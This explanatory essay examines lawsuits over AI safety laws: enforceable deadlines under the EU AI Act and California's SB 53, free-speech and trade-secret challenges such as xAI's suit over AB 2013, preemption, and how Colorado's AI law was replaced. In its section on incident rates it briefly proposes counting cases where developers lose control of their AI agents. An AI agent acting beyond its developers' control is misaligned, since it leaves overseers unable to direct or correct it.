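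Suppose Dutch law capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations and the government licensed a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. A court could annul the licence and order the government to check the logs of other large runs, without relying on any theory of AI risk. But the cap would not help a plaintiff who feared a run below it, because the government would point to the cap as proof that it had acted.

The cap would also carry less weight in a human rights claim than the 25 percent figure did. Scientists had linked that figure to a level of warming, and that warming to deaths and floods, but nobody has shown that catastrophe becomes likely at 10²⁶ operations.

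An incident rate would measure the harm more directly. Governments could agree, for example, to halve the number of times a year that developers lose control of their agents. But the count would depend on how many incidents are reported. California alleges that OpenAI had published only 27 of its 80 or so incidents. If the true number fell to 40 and OpenAI published all of them, the public count would rise by 48 percent even though the risk had halved. A government facing a court-ordered target would therefore have a reason not to improve reporting.

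A useful incident rate would need a legal definition of an incident, compulsory reporting, and an inspector who could check the logs. It would also need a denominator, such as hours of agent activity, because more agents will produce more incidents even if each is safer. With those in place, a judge could treat a missed target much as the Dutch courts treated missed emissions cuts.

### Duties that already have a date

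Until then, plaintiffs will do better suing to enforce duties that specify an official, a task and a deadline. The AI Act and SB 53 contain several.

| Duty | Deadline | Who could take it to court |
|---|---|---|
| **EU countries name the authorities that enforce the AI Act** | 2 August 2025; many missed it | The Commission, under Article 258 |
| **The Commission issues guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk** | 2 February 2026; missed | An EU country or institution, under Article 265 |
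| **California's Department of Technology recommends whether to update SB 53's definitions** | 1 January 2027, then yearly | Probably any Californian with an interest in seeing the law carried out |
| **California's Office of Emergency Services reports on critical safety incidents** | 1 January 2027, then yearly | The same |

Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission sue a country that breaks EU law. The Commission must first send a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, and the country can avoid the lawsuit by complying before the deadline in that opinion. A country that loses normally pays a fine only if it also ignores the judgment. The Commission is free to refuse to sue, as the Court of Justice held in *Star Fruit* (247/87, 1989), where a Belgian banana trader wanted it to sue France over import rules. So a citizen whose country has named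 no AI authority can complain to the Commission but cannot make it sue.

Article 265 allows legal action against EU institutions that fail to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act, wait two months, and sue within the next two. Sweden won such a case in 2015. An EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and some pesticides, required the Commission to set criteria by December 2013 for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission said it needed to study the economic effects first. The General Court held that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional, so the study did not justify the delay. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, nearly four years late.

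The AI Act's compute threshold would be harder to change this way. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to keep up with technology, and the Commission would say that no change is necessary yet. A campaign group would face a further obstacle, because private parties can use Article 265 only over an institution's failure to adopt a binding act that would be addressed to them or concern them directly and individually. Guidelines are not binding, and a general threshold would not concern the group individually. The Court of Justice turned away families from several countries on similar grounds in *Carvalho* (C-565/19 P, 2021), when they challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak.

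Short delays usually end before a judge can act. The AI Act required its code of practice for general-purpose models to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the code appeared on 10 July. If a government had called on the Commission on 3 May to act, it could not have sued until early July, about a week before the code appeared. Legislators can also move a deadline, as they did with the high-risk duties.

California is more open to ordinary plaintiffs. Its courts can issue a writ of mandate, which orders an official to perform a clear legal duty, and they often let residents seek one without showing personal harm if the duty is public. A judge could therefore order the Office of Emergency Services to publish an overdue incident report. That report would be the state's first official count, though it might leave out the attack on Hugging Face, which California decided was below SB 53's reporting threshold.

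## Challenging an AI safety law

A developer can challenge the validity of SB 53, California's AI safety law, either by suing the officials who enforce it or by raising the point in its defence when they sue. Elon Musk's company xAI has been the most active challenger so far, with suits against AI laws in California, Minnesota and Colorado.

### Three tests for compelled speech

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish documents, so the developers' most obvious argument against them is free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, but how strictly judges apply it varies greatly with what a law makes someone say.

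The test most favourable to governments comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they would still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. Under this test, a government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

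Judges apply intermediate scrutiny to most other laws on commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a business transaction. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. Judges apply strict scrutiny to most laws that control the content of other speech. The state then needs a compelling interest and must show that no less restrictive law would achieve it, and few laws pass.

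In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in a five-to-four ruling against a California law. The law required licensed pregnancy centres, many run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover this notice because it described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The law also required unlicensed centres to say that they were unlicensed. The Court rejected this notice too, although it was plainly factual, partly because a centre might have to print it in as many as 13 languages in its advertisements.

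*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. It concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, objected that companies had to reveal "whether and how they believe particular, controversial categories of content should be defined" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). The court applied strict scrutiny and held that requiring those reports probably violated the First Amendment. A developer would argue that SB 53 similarly makes it state an opinion on the contested question of whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

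### xAI v. Bonta

The main test of these rules in AI concerns a modest law. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the state's residents to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary has to cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

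xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its property without payment and was too vague. The day after suing, xAI published a short summary that it said gave away no secrets.

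On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI had standing, because it did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest account.

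On speech, Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, which normally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought it probably was, because the summaries help people choose between competing AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe xAI's argument that nobody could usefully compare models from information about their training data. xAI also claimed that the law's real purpose was to remove biased data, which might have made it controversial in the way that *NIFLA* describes. Bernal rejected this because the language about bias came from a labour federation that had lobbied for the bill, not from the statute or any legislator.

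The ruling was a limited victory for California. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, since the evidence did not yet show whether the law went further than necessary. He later paused the case while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

### The appeal and its supporters

Several groups filed briefs supporting California in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, wrote on behalf of itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups. It compared the summaries to ingredient labels on food and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also supported the law. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP's page on the case, argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best way to stop a model from helping someone build a biological or chemical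 weapon, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so without disclosure. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but a high-level summary might not show whether the material was removed.

The state wants the lenient test too. The choice of test may matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue over disclosure laws and perhaps delay them. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low", but that a broad ruling in its favour could also prevent Congress and other states from passing disclosure laws they might want.

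A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited two recent Ninth Circuit rulings on disclosure. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As far as public reporting shows, the court had not ruled by early December, and AB 2013 remained in force.

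### Drug prices and carbon emissions

The earlier of the two rulings concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information to the state. Their trade association, PhRMA, won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, the court held that the reports are commercial speech and that the duty to disclose internal pricing information survives intermediate scrutiny. The judges treated speech as commercial if it gives information about a transaction, even if it does not propose one. According to Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, they also held that a duty to report to the government, rather than to the public, faces strict scrutiny only if it forces the company to make a political or ideological statement. In February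 2026, PhRMA asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision.

The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came out on 9 November 2026, nine days before the xAI argument. A divided panel upheld part of California's climate disclosure programme and blocked the rest while the case continues. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that large companies must still report the greenhouse gases they emit directly and those from the energy they buy. The judges considered these disclosures commercial speech because they are facts about the companies' own operations that investors use, so they applied intermediate scrutiny.

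The judges applied strict scrutiny to the other two duties. The first would have required companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. The judges thought this information was about other people's conduct, and that a company might have to rely on outside estimates to produce it. The second, in a separate law, SB 261, required reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to a business. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) says the court objected that these reports called for "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue". The judges thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

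AB 2013 mostly falls on the safe side of that line, because it requires a developer to disclose what data it collected and how it used them. xAI can argue that the law also makes it describe other people's property, for example by stating whether a dataset contains copyrighted work. But the developer chose the data and put them into its own product, whereas a supplier's emissions happen whether or not its customer reports them.

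### Sorting the duties in the frontier laws

SB 53 is harder to classify because it requires disclosure of both plain facts about a product and judgments about the future, and also imposes duties that are not speech. The table applies the Ninth Circuit's recent rulings to the law's main duties. Those rulings do not bind courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there would probably consider them.

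| Duty | Nearest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| **State a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions** | A company's own emissions | Survives |
| **State how far outside evaluators took part** | A company's own emissions | Survives |
| **Report safety incidents to the state** | Oregon's drug-price reports | Survives |
| **Describe how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk** | Partly emissions, partly climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
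| **Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk** | Climate-risk reports | Most exposed |
| **Follow its own framework** | No compelled speech | Survives if the duty to write one does |
| **Hire an auditor and grant access (Illinois)** | No compelled speech | Survives |
| **Publish a summary of the auditor's findings (Illinois)** | Depends on the wording | Uncertain |

A developer challenging the duty to summarise its risk assessments would rely heavily on the climate ruling. The developer would argue that any estimate of how likely a model is to help someone kill 50 people is a prediction, and that experts and politicians disagree about it. It would add that leading companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before 2026, so California had a less restrictive option.

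California could reply that SB 261 required companies to predict how a worldwide problem would affect their profits, whereas SB 53 requires them to report on a product they built and tested themselves. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. Companies could drop or ignore their voluntary frameworks without breaking any frontier law, which is why the legislature acted. These are good answers, but judges who followed the November ruling closely might still block the summaries and leave the other reports in place.

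New York's wording could be easier to defend than California's on this point, because a company describing how it "handles" a risk is stating a fact about what it does. But the extra detail New York requires would increase the burden on the developer and make the description more likely to include secret information.

Mandatory audits raise a different problem, because the published findings are the auditor's rather than the company's. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit considered a federal rule on minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mining had helped to fund armed groups. Companies had to investigate their supplies and, in some cases, publish a statement that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The judges struck down the required statement because it made companies confess to moral responsibility for a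 war, but they did not object to the investigation. Illinois could more easily defend its audit requirement if the published summary listed what the auditor checked and found than if it had to include a verdict such as "unsafe".

Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a developer that wants a court to strike down all of SB 53 on speech grounds must also show that the act's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. SB 53 has too many ordinary reporting duties to meet that test, so a developer would do better to challenge one or two provisions. If a court struck down the duty to write a framework, it would then have to decide whether the rest of the act could work without that duty. The Ninth Circuit recently sent the same kind of question about the emissions law back to the trial judge.

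Even if the hypothetical developer won all of its free-speech claims, California's attorney general could still sue it under the Unfair Competition Law over a misleading promise to customers.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and a later law let the agency disclose much of that data. The Court held that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, while federal law promised confidentiality, could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after the promise ended could not be a taking, because Monsanto knew the rules when it chose to submit the data.

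This helps a challenger to AB 2013 more than a challenger to SB 53. AB 2013 covers models released before the legislature passed it, when developers may reasonably have expected to keep their data secret (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). But xAI must first identify a secret. Judge Bernal found that it had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI conceded that many developers' datasets overlap and never alleged that its own were unusual. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable.

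SB 53 avoids most of the problem by letting developers make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. If the invented developer's framework explained how it detects attempts to obtain bomb-making instructions, the developer could black out the detection method and publish the rest, so the state would not be taking anything. An attorney general who suspected that a company had redacted information because it was embarrassing, not because it was secret, could demand the full text.

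A developer that proved an AI law had taken its trade secrets would normally receive compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could seek compensation afterwards. A trade-secret claim is therefore a poor way to stop an AI law, unless the state provides no way to obtain compensation.

### Vague wording

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. Judges apply this test strictly when the penalty is criminal or the law might deter speech, and more leniently to business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois shop challenged an ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because businesses can be expected to read the rules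 that govern them and ask officials to clarify them.

xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal replied that xAI's own complaint used the word "dataset" without difficulty, and that a list can give fair warning without being complete. He left open harder questions, such as whether a developer must describe data behind a model it licensed from someone else, because xAI had not said that it used such models.

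Parts of SB 53 are vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. A company that failed to mention a risk of "expert-level" help with a biological weapon could fairly argue that it did not know what counted as "expert-level". That argument would be much weaker if the company had broken a promise it wrote itself.

### Rules that affect other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden interstate trade. Developers often complain that one state's AI rules end up applying nationwide.

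The Supreme Court greatly weakened that complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would bear most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has effects in other states. The producers also lost, five to four, on their claim that the law's burden on trade clearly outweighed its benefit to California.

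SB 53 treats Texan and Californian developers alike, and writing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. A state compute cap would be more open to challenge. If Nevada banned the sale within its borders of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, its lawyers would cite the pork ruling in defense. If it tried to punish a company for training a model in Texas that nobody in Nevada could use, it would be directly regulating business in another state, and a court would probably block it.

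The business groups behind the climate case also made claims under the interstate-commerce rule and federal air-pollution law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). They won their partial injunction on free-speech grounds.

### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. This is called preemption. A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power to make it. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned the airbag rule that followed the *State Farm* case. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag and sued under local law, arguing that every car should have had one. The Supreme Court ruled against her five to four because the federal rule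 was meant to let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection.

Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Later proposals, including the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft, had not become law by early December 2026.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", criticises the patchwork of state rules. An executive order can tell the president's own officials how to use powers they already have, but it cannot repeal a California statute. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Medellín*, holding that Texas did not have to follow President Bush's instruction that state courts obey an international ruling.

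The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI that would override state laws. The commission's experience with net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, suggests that the override could fail. In 2018 the commission gave up most of its authority over broadband providers and tried to stop states from writing their own rules. The D.C. Circuit held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission could not bar states from regulating where it had disclaimed its own authority. The Ninth Circuit let California's net neutrality law stand in 2022. To override state AI laws, the commission would first need a statute that gives it authority over AI models.

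The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court on grounds such as interstate commerce and preemption. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that nothing changes for a company until the government sues and a judge grants an injunction, which can take a long time.

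In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department did not immediately tell Axios whether the Task Force was behind the intervention (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Its complaint did not depend on the executive order. The government argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). That argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

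### Suing too late

A developer with a good constitutional argument can still be denied an injunction if it waits too long to seek one. In 2026, Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, which creates realistic images of people's intimate parts, with a penalty of $500,000 each time someone accesses, downloads or uses it. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later.

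Judge Donovan Frank refused, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and so did not seem to face immediate harm. He denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also thought the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state, and he did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

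Mike Masnick criticised the first ruling in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). He thought the law was badly drafted because it could cover people who edit pictures of themselves, and he pointed out that last-minute suits are common and that the penalty was enormous. His point about the penalty is fair, since it could make a company withdraw lawful features while it waits for a ruling, but xAI could have made the same argument in May.

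Judges differ in how they treat a delay in suing. xAI waited 15 months to challenge AB 2013, and Judge Bernal still examined each of its claims. *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that California's lawyers raised delay again at a 3 December hearing, telling a federal judge that Meta, TikTok and Google had waited too long to challenge a social media law that takes effect in January. A developer that wants to block New York's RAISE Act before 1 January 2027 would face the same objection, because the governor signed the final version in March.

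### Annulling an EU law

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, anyone who wants the EU courts to annul an EU measure must sue within two months, normally counted from its publication or from the day they were notified of it. The AI Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, so even with the extra days that the court rules allow, the time to challenge it directly ran out in early October 2024.

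Few developers could have sued in time anyway, because a private company has to meet the test of individual concern that the families in *Carvalho* failed. The Court of Justice set that test in *Plaumann* (25/62, 1963), where a German clementine importer challenged a Commission decision on customs duty. The importer lost because anyone could import clementines, so the decision did not single it out. The AI Act similarly applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, now or later. Member states do not have to meet this test. Poland sued over the EU's copyright directive in 2019, but lost.

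Companies can challenge an EU law indirectly in two ways. A developer in a national court can argue that the law is invalid, and the judge can refer the question to the Court of Justice, the only court that can strike it down. Irish and Austrian courts referred questions about the EU's data retention directive, which required telecoms companies to keep records of everybody's calls and messages for at least six months. The Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12, 2014), eight years after its adoption. A developer can also sue over a Commission decision addressed to it, such as a fine, and argue under Article 277 that the underlying rule is unlawful.

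The main ground in either case would be proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. The Court applies this test strictly to serious intrusions on fundamental rights, which is why it struck down the data retention directive. It is much more lenient towards economic regulation. In *Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010), mobile operators challenged an EU cap on roaming charges, and the Court upheld the cap because legislators have broad discretion and the cap was not manifestly inappropriate. A developer's complaint about the cost of documenting its models would probably fail for the same reason.

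Free speech arguments are also weaker in Europe than in America. In *Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016), the Court let the EU ban tobacco companies from printing certain claims on their packets, even true ones. It accepted that the ban restricted the companies' freedom of expression but held that protecting health justified it. A duty to report how a model might endanger life would be easier to defend.

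The two-month limit would matter most if the Commission designated Model B as posing systemic risk. A developer that missed the deadline might not be able to challenge the designation later in a national court. In *TWD* (C-188/92, 1994), the Commission had found a German textile company's subsidies unlawful. The German government told the company it could sue, but the company took no action until the authorities tried to recover the money. The Court of Justice held that it was by then too late to dispute the Commission's decision in a German court.

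## Writing AI safety law that survives litigation

A developer can benefit from a constitutional challenge without winning it. xAI challenged Colorado's first AI law, and the state repealed the law before any judge had considered xAI's arguments. The replacement law requires much less of companies, and the state cannot yet enforce it.

### How Colorado lost its first AI law

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. The bill addressed algorithmic discrimination, which happens when an AI system that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home treats people worse because of traits such as race or sex. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, National Law Review reported.

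Fifteen months later they had not done so, and Polis called a special session. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quotes Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce the law, as calling it "really problematic" in August 2025. Legislators could not agree on changes, so they only postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. Mealey’s, in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, lists terms that the company considered too poorly defined, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system". The Colorado Sun (2026) reports xAI's further claim that the law would make its chatbot promote the state's views on racial justice. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on 24 April. It objected that companies had to prevent even unintentional differences between groups, while the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

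On the same day, Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the law (StateScoop, 2026). A magistrate judge agreed three days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations until 14 days after the court rules on an injunction motion that xAI had not yet filed. The bar protects every company and extends to any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session. The order does not discuss whether the original law was constitutional.

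Colorado legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 to replace the state's 2024 AI law on 1 May, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 version "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 replacement (SB 26-189) |
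|---|---|---|
| **Core duty** | Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Tell people when AI materially influences a major decision; explain a bad outcome within 30 days; offer correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
| **Internal work** | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessments | Documentation for business customers; records kept for three years |
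| **Protection for companies** | A defence for following a recognised framework and fixing violations | 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Start** | Never took effect | 1 January 2027, with enforcement barred for now |

The lawsuit was only part of the cause. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and his working group had published a draft before xAI sued. But after nearly two years of failed attempts, legislators passed a new law within five weeks of the suit. The prospect of defending a law that the state's own attorney general had criticised probably helped. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, complained in Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) that officials had "once again" delayed protecting people.

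Weiser's department adopted rules for the new law on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the rules' "final adoption" to ask for an injunction, so the deadline is 17 December if that phrase means 19 November. But Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules become final only 20 days after publication, which would move the deadline into January. The order sets no end date if xAI never files, so the attorney general would presumably have to go back to the judge.

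Even if Colorado wins, Weiser cannot penalise violations that companies commit before the bar on enforcement ends. He has said that he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, correctly objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind future decisions, and Weiser's term ends in January.

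The federal government remains a party, but it would need a different argument because the new law contains neither the duty nor the exemption the government attacked. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still named the repealed law. xAI could still argue that the required notices are compelled speech, though most of them state facts about a company's own system.

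### Europe waited for its standards

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in July 2026 without any pressure from a court, through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that standards were missing, and the design of its proposal supports that. In November 2025 it suggested that the duties start a few months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and by the two new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept only the dates. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and for these a code of practice could stand in for the missing standards.

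But the missing standards did not force a delay, because companies could legally have complied without them and the Commission could have written its own specifications once the standards bodies missed their deadline. Many countries had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but changed its position a few months later when the standards had still not arrived.

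Colorado's timetable had a similar weakness, because the attorney general's deadline for writing the rules is the day the duties begin. Companies in both places could fairly complain that they had to prepare before the text was finished.

### Numbers, general duties and who can change them

A fixed number, such as SB 53's 10²⁶ operations, gives companies fair warning and judges something to measure. But companies can stay just below it, as Model B's developer did with the European threshold, and technical progress makes it obsolete. A general duty covers dangers that legislators did not foresee. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) chose "reasonable care", a standard that judges routinely apply in negligence cases. That standard works less well for frontier AI because there is little settled practice to show what careful developers do.

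Legislators can combine specific rules with a general standard. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a court would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements and the attorney general's rules, but the state could still have rebutted the presumption. Under the AI Act, models above a numerical threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Both designs give companies a clear target and let the government act when a company meets the target but is still dangerous, though they also create more issues to litigate.

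Somebody then has to keep the threshold current. In California, the Department of Technology gives yearly advice, but only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing an amendment, which is democratic but slow. In Europe, the Commission can change it unless Parliament or the member states object. Colorado's new law lets the attorney general clarify its central phrase, "materially influence", with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

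If a statute lets an American agency move a compute threshold, challengers will argue that only Congress can make law. The Supreme Court rejected a version of that argument by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where telephone companies had to pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers at a rate set by the agency. The majority thought Congress had given the agency enough guidance. The statute should therefore state what the threshold is for, and preferably how far the agency can move it.

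### Who can enforce the law, and what protects a company

Illinois and Texas, which both protect people's fingerprints and face scans, offer a rough comparison of enforcement with and without private lawsuits. Illinois's 2008 law lets individuals sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's 2009 law, and none did so until 2022, when Texas sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled for $1.4 billion. Private lawsuits brought enforcement years earlier, but they also made enormous claims possible. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. Illinois legislators limited the damages the next year.

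Colorado shows the risk of relying on a single enforcer. Because only Weiser could enforce the law, his agreement with xAI stopped enforcement against everyone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps that arrangement and gives his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. For frontier AI, legislators could let district attorneys sue as well, or let private plaintiffs seek a court order but not damages. Either change would make it harder for one official to suspend enforcement, without creating claims in the billions. More enforcers would also mean more conflicting rulings.

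Companies ask for safe harbours in return. The strongest argument for these is that a company will follow a standard sooner if doing so protects it in court. The argument against them is that the standard may have little to do with the danger. Colorado dropped its defence for companies that follow the NIST or ISO frameworks, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains. The state kept a much narrower protection for lenders, who need not send a second notice if their federally required notice already contains the same information.

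The 60-day period for fixing violations also protects companies. It suits a missing notice, which a company can send late. It would suit the hypothetical developer only before release, when 60 days is enough time for an evaluation, because nobody can undo the exposure after release. Colorado's attorney general can skip the warning if he thinks a company cannot fix the violation, or if the company broke the law knowingly, as this developer did.

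### Planning for a partial defeat

A severability clause directs judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. SB 53 has one. The new Colorado act does not, but a general state statute directs courts to do much the same. Drafters lose nothing by including the clause, though it cannot save provisions that make no sense on their own. Judges also sometimes sever in ways the drafters would not have chosen.

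In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones because Congress had exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption unconstitutionally favoured speech about collecting those debts over political and other speech. It struck out the exemption but left the ban, so the challengers still could not make their calls. A judge who objected only to the diversity exemption in Colorado's 2024 law could likewise have removed it and kept the rest, leaving companies with a broader duty than before.

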